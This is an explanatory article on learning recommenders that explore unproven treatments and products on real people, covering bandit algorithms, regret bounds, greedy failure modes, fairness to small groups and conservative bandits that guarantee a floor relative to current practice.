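# Safety constraints on learning recommenders in medicine and finance: the risks of trying unproven treatments, investments and products on live users

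## What does it mean for a recommender to explore on real people?

A recommender system is software that picks something for a particular person from a larger set, such as a film, a news story or an advertisement. Many of these systems are *learning recommenders*, which choose an option for each person, record the outcome, and use it to adjust their later choices. Learning recommenders can in principle also choose drugs, doses, loans or investment products.

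A learning recommender can find out how good an option is only by giving it to someone. Sometimes it has to pick an option that looks worse than another on present evidence, because that evidence is thin and the option may turn out to be better. This is called *exploration*, and it is riskier in a clinic or at a lender, where someone may lose health or savings, than on a film service, where the likely harm is a dull evening.

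### A clinic with two treatments

Suppose patients with the same disease keep arriving at a clinic. Standard care works for 30% of them. A newer drug would work for 50%, but nobody knows that yet. Villar and Jacko use these rates in *Bandit Procedures for Designing Patient-Centric Clinical Trials* to calculate what would happen to 148 patients under various rules for choosing between the two treatments.

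The two treatments are the clinic's *options*. Researchers call them "arms", after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes a gambler facing several machines that look identical but pay out differently. The *reward* is the number that records how well a chosen option turned out, here 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. Rewards are rarely this easy to define in real systems. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025), a guide built around the trial of a health app, lists *how to define a relevant reward* as the first difficulty.

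After each patient, the clinic learns the outcome of the treatment it gave and nothing about the other one. This is called *bandit feedback*. Similarly, a news site learns whether a reader clicked the headline it showed but not whether the reader would have clicked another, and a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Someone who buys a single stock gets more information, because published prices show how all the other stocks did that day. A *bandit algorithm* is a rule for making repeated choices under bandit feedback that balances learning about the options against getting good results now. A *contextual bandit* also uses facts about each person, such as age or test results, to try to learn which option suits which kind of person.

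*Regret* is the total reward lost by not having chosen the best option from the start. Write $\mu^*$ for the success rate of the best treatment and $\mu_{a_t}$ for the rate of the treatment that patient $t$ received. Over $T$ patients,

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}).$$

Each patient on standard care adds 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to the clinic's regret, and each patient on the newer drug adds nothing. If all 148 patients got the newer drug, the clinic could expect 74 recoveries. An equal split gives 59.2, a regret of 14.8. If the clinic never tried the newer drug, it could expect 44.4, a regret of 29.6, and it would never find out how many recoveries its caution had lost.

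Standard care is the clinic's *baseline*, the established option it would use if it were not trying to learn. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, point out that an organisation usually has plenty of data on its existing policy and can estimate its performance well. The best option is unknown until the learning is over. Comparing an algorithm with the baseline and comparing it with the best option can lead to different conclusions for a long time. An algorithm with low regret in the long run may still do worse than the baseline at the beginning, when it explores most, and Kazerouni and colleagues note that ordinary online algorithms carry no guarantee about that period. Had the newer drug worked for only 10% of patients, every early patient who received it would have been 20 percentage points less likely to recover than under standard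 care.

### Three rules for choosing

After 14 patients, the clinic might find that four of the ten given standard care recovered, compared with one of the four given the newer drug. The observed recovery rates would be 40% and 25%, so standard care would be ahead by bad luck, even though it is the worse treatment.

A clinic that always gave the treatment with the highest estimate might now never return to the newer drug. The newer drug's estimate stays at 25% until another patient takes it, while the estimate for standard care will drift towards its true value of 30%, which is still higher. All three rules below give the clinic a way to try the newer drug again.

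The simplest method is to choose at random a fixed share of the time, which the literature calls epsilon-greedy. With the share at 10%, the clinic gives nine patients in ten the current leader and flips a coin for the tenth. While standard care leads, the newer drug therefore goes to about 5% of patients, enough for the clinic to discover its mistake eventually. But the coin-flipping never stops. Even after the evidence has settled in favour of the newer drug, 5% of patients still get standard care, which means one fewer recovery per hundred patients. Even so, *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Kuleshov and Precup, 2014) compared the popular rules in simulation and found that simple ones of this kind beat the theoretically better-founded ones in most settings.

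Upper confidence bounds, or UCB, direct exploration to where the uncertainty is. A *confidence bound* is an upper or lower limit within which the true value lies with a stated high probability. The rule computes an optimistic score for each treatment and picks the higher:

$$\text{score} = \text{observed rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln(t+1)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients who have had that treatment, $t$ is the number treated so far, and $\alpha$ sets how optimistic the rule is. With $\alpha = 2$, as in the original version, standard care scores 0.40 + 0.74 = 1.14 and the newer drug scores 0.25 + 1.16 = 1.41, so the next patient gets the newer drug. These scores exceed 1, the highest possible recovery rate, because the bounds are very loose after so few patients. As more patients receive a treatment, its bonus shrinks and its score depends more on its results.

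The choice of $\alpha$ matters a lot. Villar and Jacko report that a value of about 0.18 gives patients close to the best results in trials of realistic size. With that value, standard care scores 0.62 and the newer drug 0.60, so the next patient gets standard care. If that patient fails to recover, the score for standard care drops to 0.58 and the clinic switches to the newer drug.

Thompson sampling uses probabilities instead of bounds. The clinic starts by treating every recovery rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each treatment, then updates on the results. After the 14 patients above, the probability that the newer drug is the better of the two is about 35%, so the next patient gets it with that probability. In practice, a computer does this by drawing one recovery rate for each treatment from the updated probabilities and picking the treatment with the higher draw. If the patient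 receives the newer drug, the 35% rises to 52% if the patient recovers and falls to 26% otherwise.

For that one patient, Thompson sampling is worse than always choosing the treatment that currently looks better. A patient who is certain to get standard care has a 35% chance of being on the wrong treatment. Under Thompson sampling, the chance is 2 × 0.35 × 0.65, or about 45%. The patient bears the extra ten percentage points of risk so that the clinic can learn which treatment is better.

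Villar and Jacko worked out how several rules would perform on all 148 patients. The last column gives the statistical power, the chance that a standard test at the end would detect that the newer drug is better.

| Rule | Share of patients on the newer drug | Expected recoveries | Regret | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care only | 0% | 44.4 | 29.6 | 0% |
| Equal split | 50% | 59.2 | 14.8 | 80.5% |
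| Always the current leader | 69% | 64.9 | 9.1 | 1.2% |
| Thompson sampling | 69% | 64.9 | 9.1 | 79.5% |
| UCB, α = 2 | 73% | 65.9 | 8.1 | 78.6% |
| UCB, α = 0.18 | 88% | 70.4 | 3.6 | 35.6% |
| Newer drug from the start | 100% | 74.0 | 0 | 0% |

The Thompson row comes from an earlier simulation and most of the others from exact calculation, so small differences between them mean little. Following the leader does about as well as Thompson sampling on average, but its number of recoveries varies more, with a standard deviation of 14.5 against 6.6, because it tends to settle on one treatment early, sometimes the wrong one. The tuned UCB rule does best for the patients, but it leaves only about 18 of them on standard care, too few for a comparison that would convince other clinics.

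### Patients in 1933

William R. Thompson, a Yale biostatistician, proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 with the assignment of patients in mind. He hoped to save "individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment" (quoted in Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026, *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*). Don Berry, a statistician who brought Thompson's rule into cancer trials, dates the modern randomized clinical trial to the late 1940s in an interview with Stangl, Inoue and Irony (2012), *Celebrating 70*. Berry also notes that Thompson wrote of fixing the "fraction" of individuals to receive each treatment, which may or may not have meant assigning them by chance.

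The arithmetic was laborious, so Thompson built a machine. *On the Theory of Apportionment* (Thompson, 1935) describes a cardboard box lid, folded into a triangle, in which he shuffled ball bearings, some of them dulled in copper sulphate. The order in which they lined up along the long side selected the next treatment with the right probability. In one set of four runs, he compared a treatment that always failed with one that failed half the time. Each run had 40 trials, and the treatment that always failed received 5, 9, 7 and 5 of them.

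Technology companies rediscovered the method in the 2000s and now use it widely to choose which version of a web page to display. Sokolova and colleagues take this as a hint that the case for it is at least as strong in medicine, where lives are at stake instead of advertising revenue. Higher stakes make it more valuable to move patients quickly to the better treatment, but they also increase the harm that each exploratory choice can do. The comparison with web pages does not show which effect is larger.

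### Why old records are often not enough

A clinic with years of records may be able to avoid some exploration through *off-policy evaluation*, which uses past records to estimate how a new policy would have done. This can spare people many bad options, but two features of medical records make the estimation difficult.

Doctors do not assign treatments at random, so patient records can make a treatment look better than it is. Suppose a newer drug were no better than standard care, and that 70% of mild cases and 20% of severe cases recovered on either. If doctors gave the drug to 80 mild and 20 severe cases, 60 of those 100 patients would recover. If they gave standard care to 40 mild and 60 severe cases, 40 would recover. The records would show a gap of 20 percentage points, caused entirely by which patients got the drug. William Cheselden, an 18th-century surgeon, warned that comparisons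 of death rates after bladder-stone operations had to take account of the ages of each surgeon's patients, according to the James Lind Library's *Comparing different treatments given to groups of people*. An analyst can correct for age or severity if somebody recorded it, but not for a doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient looked frail.

Records also contain no outcomes for choices that nobody made. If the clinic never gave the newer drug to anyone over 75, any estimate for those patients is an extrapolation from younger people. Kazerouni and colleagues make the same point mathematically, noting that data from the baseline policy alone may determine the unknown quantities only in a limited part of the problem. A clinic can know precisely how well standard care works and still know nothing about the alternative until somebody tries it.

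### How a bandit differs from an A/B test and a fixed trial

Exploring on real people does not require a bandit algorithm. Medicine has long relied on the randomized controlled trial, and websites on the A/B test, in which random halves of the visitors get different versions of a page. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, treats these as two names for one statistical design, randomized equal allocation. But a trial has a written protocol and patients who have agreed to take part, while a company can start an A/B test in an afternoon, and most visitors never hear of it.

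In both, the organisers fix the odds of assignment in advance. The ratio is usually 1:1, though some trials use 2:1 in favour of the new treatment. Interim results may end a trial early, but they do not change the next patient's chances. Afterwards, somebody analyses the data and decides what everyone will get from then on.

Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, distinguish fixed from response-adaptive randomization. Under fixed randomization, the probability that a patient gets treatment $k$ is constant. Under *response-adaptive randomization*, that probability depends on all the earlier assignments and outcomes, so that treatments with better results so far get more patients. Among bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling is response-adaptive randomization, but UCB is not, because it uses chance only to break ties. A doctor who knew the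 records could therefore predict UCB's next assignment. Trialists worry about this because a doctor who can foresee the assignment can also influence which patient receives it.

The two approaches also have different aims. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) observes that most bandit algorithms minimize regret and leave statistical inference aside, although health research needs inference just as much as low regret. A company that has moved most of its web traffic to the better page has little reason to care whether it could prove the difference, but a clinic does, because patients elsewhere depend on the answer.

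### What is different about treatments and loans

All the rules above assume that the clinic learns each patient's outcome before the next patient arrives. This is nearly true for clicks. Suppose instead that the clinic takes in five patients a week and can judge recovery only after six months. It will have treated 130 of its 148 patients before the first result comes in, so any algorithm will have had almost nothing to learn from. Survival outcomes are harder still, because some patients drop out and others are alive when the study ends, which makes the reward incomplete as well as late. *Variance-Adaptive Upper Confidence Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Kaplan–Meier Survival Estimation* (2026) explains that standard bandit algorithms do not directly apply to such data. Loans have the same problem, since a borrower may pay on time for two years and default in the third.

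Sample sizes are also small in medicine. Digital marketers can try things on millions of users at negligible cost, whereas Villar and Jacko cite costs of more than $100,000 per trial patient for some diseases. A contextual bandit makes the shortage worse, because dividing 148 patients by age, sex and stage of disease soon leaves groups of five or six. In a passage that Jacko quotes, Thompson wrote that his method would be important where data accumulate slowly or "the individuals treated are valuable, or both".

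Exploration in medicine and finance can also cause irreversible harm. A viewer who dislikes a film can turn it off, but a patient whose tumour grows during six months on the weaker drug cannot get those months back, and someone who loses their savings shortly before retirement may have no time to rebuild them. Summing regret over all users is reasonable for clicks, but it does not capture this kind of harm, because one patient's gain offsets another's lost recovery.

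Doctors and financial advisers have a duty to the individual in front of them, while a film service has no such duty, or much less of one. This duty can count both for and against an adaptive design. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) cites the responsibility to minimize the number of people who get unsafe or inferior treatment as a reason to prefer adaptive designs. In the clinic example, Thompson sampling gives the better drug to roughly 100 of the 148 patients, compared with 74 under an equal split. But the algorithm may give the fifteenth patient a drug that has so far helped one person in four, and that patient could fairly ask the doctor to justify the choice.

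## What does trying unproven options cost, and who bears it?

The doctor could answer that somebody has to take the drug that looks worse, or the clinic may never find out whether it is better. The number of people who must take it depends on how hard the two drugs are to tell apart. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) proved a minimum for this number that no consistently good rule can beat in the long run. They introduce the problem with a gambler at a slot machine, then call clinical trials "a more worthy setting".

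### The minimum number of people

A rule counts as consistently good if its regret eventually grows more slowly than any power of the number of people $T$, such as $\sqrt{T}$ or $T^{0.1}$, whatever the true success rates are. This excludes rules like "always give drug A", whose regret is zero if drug A is better but large if it is worse.

Suppose the best option succeeds at rate $p^*$ and an inferior one at rate $p$. When $T$ is large, a consistently good rule must give the inferior option to at least about

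$$\frac{\ln T}{\mathrm{KL}(p, p^*)}$$

people out of $T$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one outcome provides, on average, for telling the two rates apart:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, p^*) = p \ln\frac{p}{p^*} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p^*}.$$

To see roughly where the formula comes from, suppose one drug works for 60% of patients and another for 50%, and the clinic drops the second drug after $n$ patients. The clinic must consider that the second drug may really be slightly better than the first and have done worse by chance. If so, the chance of such poor results is roughly $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Dropping the better drug by mistake would leave almost all of the clinic's $T$ patients with the worse one, so the clinic needs to keep the chance of this mistake to about 1 in $T$. Setting $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}} = 1/T$ gives $n = \ln T/\mathrm{KL}$.

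For these two drugs, KL is about 0.0204. With 10,000 patients, $\ln T$ is about 9.21, so about 450 patients get the worse drug. Each of them is ten percentage points less likely to recover, so about 45 fewer patients recover than if everyone had received the better drug. Splitting the patients equally between the drugs would mean 500 fewer recoveries. Lai and Robbins also constructed rules that use upper confidence bounds to reach the minimum as $T$ grows.

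The number of patients given the worse drug rises very slowly with the total number of patients. With a million patients instead of 10,000, the formula gives about 680.

### When the formula gives an impossible answer

Now suppose the drugs work for 60% and 58% of patients. KL falls to about 0.00083, and the formula gives about 11,100 patients on the worse drug, more than the total of 10,000.

The theorem is *asymptotic*, meaning that it describes what happens as $T$ grows without limit and gives no guarantee for any particular number of patients. Here 10,000 patients are too few for the formula to apply. Even if the clinic split them equally between the drugs, a standard statistical test would detect the difference only about half the time. A learning recommender could therefore treat all of them without establishing which drug is better. The harm is limited, because giving all 10,000 patients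 the worse drug would result in only 200 fewer successes.

The formula can also mislead when its answer looks plausible. For the clinic with 148 patients and success rates of 30% and 50%, it gives a figure of 61 patients on standard care, but Villar and Jacko report that Thompson sampling left only about 46 on it. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, explain why the two figures don't contradict each other. In their simulations, some algorithms stay well below the "lower bound" throughout any experiment of reasonable length.

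Garivier and colleagues divide learning into three phases. At first the algorithm can barely distinguish the options, so it uses them about equally and regret grows almost linearly. In the second phase, differences between the options begin to show. Regret grows logarithmically, as Lai and Robbins describe, only in the last phase, when new trials merely confirm what earlier ones showed. They warn that many applications may never reach this phase, especially if there are many options.

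They also prove a bound that holds for any number of patients and covers every rule that gives the best option at least an equal share of patients on average. For the drugs with rates of 60% and 58%, such a rule must give the worse drug to at least a quarter of the first 150 patients. The bound never guarantees more than about 45 patients on the worse drug, all of them among the first 270. For a trial of 10,000 patients, the guaranteed minimum is therefore still about 45, while the estimate from the other theorem is 11,100, which is more patients than the trial has. A clinic has to simulate its own case to get a useful estimate.

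### Early patients and small groups

Early patients bear more of this cost than later ones. If the number of patients given the worse drug followed the Lai–Robbins formula throughout, with success rates of 60% and 50%, about 340 of the first 1,000 patients (34%) would get it, compared with about 110 of the next 9,000 (just over 1%). The formula is only a rough guide this early, but later patients generally benefit from what is learned by treating earlier ones.

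Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, describe the cost of exploration as an externality, an undesirable side effect that one party's presence has on another. The current user bears a cost because the system tries unproven options to learn what will work for future users. This is one reason a patient's consent matters in medicine. In lending, the lender bears part of the cost itself because it loses money when an exploratory loan defaults.

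How much early patients should give up depends on how many later patients the designers take into account. Villar and Jacko note that designers usually set the algorithm to get the best results for patients in the trial, but could also include everyone who will receive the winning treatment afterwards. Counting these future patients tends to make the best policy put more emphasis on learning, which can make the trial worse for the people in it.

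Members of small groups may also be more likely to get the worse treatment. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 patients have a genetic variant that could change how the drugs work, so the algorithm learns about them separately. By the same rough formula, about 34% of them would get the worse drug, compared with about 5% of the other 9,000, because the small group never gets past the early stage, when the algorithm assigns the worse drug most often. Pooling everyone's data would spread the risk more evenly, but the algorithm might then give people with the variant a drug that suits only the majority.

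A minority can also be worse off because of who else uses the system. In an example from Raghavan and colleagues, drivers have to cross one of two bridges to reach the same place. The majority, 95%, can reach only the top bridge. Of the remaining 5%, one in twenty can reach both bridges and the rest can reach only the bottom one. The algorithm can choose a bridge only for the drivers who can reach both, who make up 0.25% of the total.

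A UCB-type algorithm soon has plenty of data on the top bridge and much less on the bottom one, so it tends to send drivers who have a choice over the bottom bridge to learn more about it. If the top bridge is faster, these drivers lose time because the majority is there. Without the majority, the algorithm would have more data on the bottom bridge and would usually send them over the top. If the bottom bridge is faster, the majority's presence helps them instead. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do as well in both cases as the better of the two arrangements, with or without the majority. The same could happen in a clinic where most patients can take only tablets, some can have only injections, and a few can have either.

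However, the losses in this example are tiny. In the mathematical version, the difference between the bridges' success rates shrinks as the number of drivers grows. With a million drivers, the difference is a tenth of a percentage point, so the roughly 2,500 drivers with a choice could lose at most about 2.5 successes in total. The proof shows that more data can leave a minority worse off, but not that the loss is large.

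### The cost of never exploring

A clinic could spare its early patients from experimentation by always choosing the treatment with the best results so far, which computer scientists call a *greedy* algorithm. But as in the earlier example with 14 patients, it might then keep using the worse treatment permanently.

Suppose the clinic tries each drug on one patient, then greedily gives every later patient the drug with the higher success rate so far. If the true success rates are 60% and 50%, there is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance that the better drug fails and the worse one succeeds. The clinic then never uses the better drug again, because that drug's observed success rate stays at zero while the worse drug's stays above zero. Over 10,000 patients, this loses about 1,000 successes. With a 20% chance of this happening, the average loss is about 200 successes, more than four times the 45 that the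 Lai–Robbins formula gives for a rule that keeps exploring.

Trying each drug on ten patients first would almost rule out this exact trap, because the better drug would have to fail all ten, but milder bad luck can have the same result. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bandit Social Learning* that greedy algorithms fail far more often than this calculation suggests, and that the chance of failure scales with the gap between the two options. They had in mind customers who read each other's reviews and then choose. Doctors who each pick the treatment with the best record would behave in much the same way, even with no algorithm involved.

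Banihashem and colleagues found that decision-makers who rate uncertain options below their observed averages are about as likely to get stuck on a worse option as those who rely on the averages alone. A small share of sufficiently optimistic decision-makers, who rate uncertain options above their averages as UCB does, can greatly reduce the losses. All patients can therefore benefit even if only some take part in exploration.

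A clinic may keep choosing the worse treatment without seeing any sign of its mistake. Suppose standard care works for 50% of patients and a new drug for 60%, but early bad luck has convinced the clinic that the drug works for only 40%. The clinic gives everyone standard care and half of them recover, as it expected. Because it no longer gives anyone the drug, it never sees a result that would correct its estimate. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) call this kind of false belief a *decoy* in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*.

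Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy algorithms have some chance of getting stuck whenever a decoy exists, though the chance may be very small. The algorithms are safe only if knowing the success rate of each inferior option is enough to tell that the option is inferior. This would be true if, for example, the clinic knew that the two rates added up to 110%, but clinics rarely know anything like that. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a lasting risk of failure as typical for bandits that use no information about individual people.

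### When variety among patients replaces exploration

A contextual bandit uses information about each person, such as age, and this can make greedy algorithms much safer. If one drug works better for older patients and another for younger ones, a greedy algorithm gives each drug to the patients it seems to suit. Its estimate of the age at which to switch may be wrong, but it still gives both drugs to some patients and so keeps learning about both.

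Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that a greedy algorithm can then do about as well as any other. Its regret grows in proportion to $\ln T$, the slowest growth possible in their setting. The proof requires two options, outcomes that depend on a weighted sum of each patient's characteristics, and not too many patients for whom the options are almost equally good. It also requires *covariate diversity*. Write $X$ for the list of numbers that describes a patient. For every direction $u$, the matrix

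$$\mathbb{E}\left[XX^{\top}\,\mathbf{1}\{X^{\top}u \ge 0\}\right]$$

must have a smallest eigenvalue above some fixed positive number. In plainer terms, however wrong the current estimates are, each option must still go to a group of patients who vary in every measured characteristic. The algorithm can then correct any error in its estimates from the patients it would have treated anyway.

Raghavan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for groups. If patients' characteristics contain enough random variation, a greedy algorithm almost removes the harm that a majority can do to a minority. The impossibility in the bridge example depends on users falling into only a few rigid types.

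These conditions will often fail in a clinic. Covariate diversity rules out an *intercept*, the part of a treatment's effect that is the same for everyone. Most medical models need one, because one drug may be better than another for all patients. With an intercept, an unlucky start can make the better drug look worse for every patient, and a greedy algorithm will stop using it. Many trials also compare more than two options. Slivkins and colleagues found that if researchers can assume only that similar patients have similar outcomes, rather than a specific formula such as a weighted sum, greedy algorithms risk getting stuck on a worse option in almost every case.

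The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a greedy algorithm may still work when they don't hold. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by other researchers in which a greedy algorithm beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. Bastani's team also looked more closely at four health datasets. They presented the patients to each algorithm in random order and gave it 1 point for each correct answer.

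| Dataset | Options | What happened to the greedy algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings (EEG) | 2 | Learned well, among the lowest regret |
| Eye movements | 3 | Learned well, among the lowest regret |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 3 | Got stuck on a worse policy |
| Warfarin dosing | 3 | Lowest regret, but never gave the high dose |

So the greedy algorithm learned properly on two of the four datasets. The first three involve classification rather than choosing a treatment, and four datasets are far too few to estimate how often the algorithm would succeed across medicine. But they do show that a clinic cannot assume the algorithm will succeed, even with dozens of facts about each patient.

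Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts without deliberate exploration and regularly checks whether the data on each option are varied enough to correct its estimates. If they are not, it switches to a standard algorithm that explores. In simulations of 10,000 people, using a model with an intercept, it switched in 69 of 1,000 runs in one setting and 139 in another, and it had the lowest regret of the algorithms tested. This is a better starting point for a clinic than always exploring or never exploring, because patients are exposed to the risks of exploration only when there is evidence that the clinic needs it. However, the check takes time, and patients who arrive before the switch may get a worse treatment because of an early mistake.

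### Why a low total can hide severe harm

The right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, varies widely between patients. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a clot, and too much can cause dangerous bleeding. In the test by Bastani and colleagues, the greedy algorithm had the lowest regret although it failed every patient who needed the high dose. There were so few of these patients that failing them all added less regret than experimenting on others to identify them. Bastani and colleagues note that the other algorithms would eventually have overtaken the greedy one with more patients, and that the greedy one would have done badly if mistakes with high-dose patients had counted for more.

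Regret is a sum, so it counts a loss of one percentage point for each of 100 people the same as the certain loss of one person's recovery. It would also be the same whether the 45 lost successes in the first example were spread across patients of every kind or all fell on patients with one rare condition. Picard (2023), in *Does Personalized Allocation Make Our Experimental Designs More Fair?*, identifies minimizing this sum as a utilitarian goal and contrasts it with goals such as giving everyone an equal chance of treatment. A randomized trial with fixed odds may be fairer than a bandit algorithm by the equal-chance standard, even if its regret is higher.

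The reward can also fail to count harm. Suppose drug A cures 60% of patients and leaves the rest unchanged, while drug B cures 62%, leaves 36% unchanged and kills 2%. If the reward is 1 for a cure and 0 for anything else, drug B has the higher average reward, and regret counts every patient given drug A as a loss. Giving drug B to 10,000 patients would produce 200 more cures than drug A, but also 200 deaths.

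Subtracting one point for each death would only give the two drugs equal scores. Subtracting ten would favour drug A, but the algorithm would still choose a drug that caused one more death if it also produced eleven more cures. Changing the penalty changes how many extra cures outweigh a death. Ruling out that trade-off would require a separate limit on the harm to each person.

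## How can an algorithm promise to do no worse overall than current practice?

Nobody can promise that an untested drug will not harm a particular patient. Limiting the total loss is easier, because good results from people who get the established option can make up for bad results from people who try something new. A *floor* is a guaranteed minimum on outcomes, usually a fraction of what the baseline would give. A *cumulative floor* applies to the running total over everyone served so far.

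*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm, Conservative UCB, that keeps its total reward above a set floor while it learns. The paper gives the example of a fictional company whose manager wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The manager could run an A/B test on a tenth of the visitors, but if the versions are almost equally good, the test may take too long to find the best one.

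### The exploration budget

Write $\mu_0$ for the average reward of the baseline and $\alpha$ for the fraction of it that the organisation is willing to lose. The floor requires that, after every person $t$,

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{a_s} \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t.$$

The left side is the total expected reward of the options chosen for the first $t$ people. If standard care works for 50% of a clinic's patients and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the clinic must expect at least 45 recoveries from its first 100 patients and 450 from its first 1,000. It can therefore do up to 10% worse than current practice without breaking the promise.

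The *budget* is the amount by which the total exceeds the floor. Each patient on standard care adds 0.05 to it, because standard care gives 0.5 expected recoveries and the floor requires only 0.45. An untested drug might not work at all, so one trial of it could reduce the budget by the full 0.45. The clinic can therefore run its first trial after giving standard care to nine patients. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, each patient on standard care adds only 0.005 and a trial could reduce the budget by 0.495, so the clinic needs to give standard care to 99 patients first.

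For each new patient, Conservative UCB first picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound, as ordinary UCB would. It then calculates how low the running total could be if the patient got that option, using the lower confidence bound as the success rate of every option except the baseline. If that total would still reach the floor, the patient gets the chosen option. Otherwise the patient gets the baseline, and the budget grows.

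The check applies the latest lower bounds to earlier patients as well as to the next one. If the first 50 patients on a new drug do well, the drug's lower bound rises, and each of those patients then counts for more in the total. Good results can therefore allow more exploration without further use of the baseline.

An ordinary trial that splits patients equally is much less strict than this. If no patients recovered on the new drug, the trial would produce only half as many recoveries as giving everyone standard care.

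### From one patient in ten to everyone

Suppose the newer drug works for 60% of patients, compared with 50% for standard care, and the clinic knows only the second figure. For outcomes that are either success or failure, it can use the following lower bound after $n$ patients have taken the drug:

$$\text{observed rate} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(n^3/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The clinic replaces any negative result with zero. Here $\delta$, set at 5%, is the permitted chance that the bounds are ever wrong. The interval is a tighter version of one that Wu and colleagues suggest for noisier rewards. The table shows what happens with $\alpha$ at 0.1 if the observed success rate stays at 60%.

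| Patient to get the newer drug | Lower bound on its success rate | Standard-care patients needed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0% | 9 |
| 10th | 0% | 90 |
| 50th | 21% | 237 |
| 100th | 31% | 282 |
| 140th | 35% | 288 |
| 200th | 38% | 271 |

At first, only one patient in ten gets the newer drug. The clinic learns faster as the lower bound rises, and after about 430 patients it no longer needs to use standard care. By then about 290 patients have received standard care. Each was ten percentage points less likely to recover than on the newer drug, so the floor has led to about 29 fewer recoveries than if everyone had received the newer drug.

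Setting a stricter floor, by cutting the permitted loss $\alpha$ to 0.01, raises the same calculation's result to about 4,700 patients on standard care and 470 lost recoveries. Making the guarantee more certain has a much smaller effect. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, reducing $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% raises the number of patients on standard care only from 290 to about 365. A clinic worried that the guarantee might fail can therefore make failure very unlikely by keeping relatively few extra patients on standard care.

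The floor applies to expected recoveries, not to the number of patients who actually recover, however small $\delta$ is. Even a clinic that gave everyone standard care would have a 38% chance of four or fewer recoveries among its first ten patients, below the floor of 4.5. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) puts the floor on rewards actually received, but this requires a baseline with a predictable payoff, such as a bank deposit.

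### Why the cost is added and not multiplied

Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, Conservative UCB keeps the floor and has a regret of order at most

$$\sqrt{TKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of people, $K$ is the number of alternatives to the baseline, and $L$ is a factor that grows very slowly with $T$. Ordinary UCB has regret of the same order as the first term. The second term is the extra regret from the floor, and it grows much more slowly than the first, so in a long enough run the floor adds almost nothing to the average loss per person.

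The extra loss from the safety constraint is an added term because the algorithm relies on the baseline less over time. In the clinic example, standard care has to offset possible losses from the trials only until the drug's lower bound is high enough, whether the clinic goes on to treat 1,000 patients or a million. In a more detailed version of the bound, the extra loss also depends on the gap between the baseline and the best option. If standard care is almost as good as the best drug, giving it to a few hundred extra patients does little harm.

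The obvious alternative, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to save first and explore later. The clinic gives everyone standard care until the budget could cover the worst total loss that ordinary UCB might cause, and then switches to UCB. That loss is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{KT}$. The clinic saves only $\alpha\mu_0 = 0.05$ per patient, so the number of patients in the saving phase is 20 times the worst loss. If standard care is clearly worse than the best drug, this long saving phase multiplies regret in the same way.

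For 10,000 patients and one newer drug, BudgetFirst would give standard care to more than 4,500 patients before the first trial, ignoring constant factors. With 40,000 patients, that number would double. Conservative UCB needs only about 290 patients on standard care first in both cases, because it starts with small trials and uses their results to determine how much more testing it can risk.

Wu and colleagues also prove that some price is unavoidable. Suppose an algorithm keeps the floor whatever the success rates of the alternatives turn out to be. In the worst case, its expected regret is at least the larger of roughly

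$$\frac{\sqrt{KT}}{7.2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{K}{51\,\alpha\mu_0}.$$

This matches what Conservative UCB achieves, apart from $L$ and the constants. The lower bound holds even if the algorithm has to meet the floor only once, at the end. So in the worst case, protecting early patients as well as the final total makes little difference to regret.

It can make more difference in a typical case. Wu and colleagues simulated a baseline with an average reward of 0.5, one alternative with 0.6 and three with 0.4. They ran one set of tests with 10,000 choices and different values of $\alpha$, and another with $\alpha$ at 0.1 and different numbers of choices, averaging about 4,000 runs for each result. Conservative UCB had higher regret when the floor was strict, but with $\alpha$ at 0.1 it eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB. An algorithm that had to meet the floor only at the end had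 a significant advantage because it could explore early, but it broke the floor in the early rounds, when a clinic's first patients would be at risk.

### When people differ

Kazerouni and colleagues extended the cumulative floor to contextual bandits. Their baseline can be a policy that gives different options to different people, as a doctor's usual practice does. They assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of known characteristics, with unknown weights. The algorithm keeps the set of weights that are reasonably consistent with the data. Before using its preferred option, it calculates what the running total would be under the least favourable weights in the set, and uses the baseline instead if that total would be below the floor.

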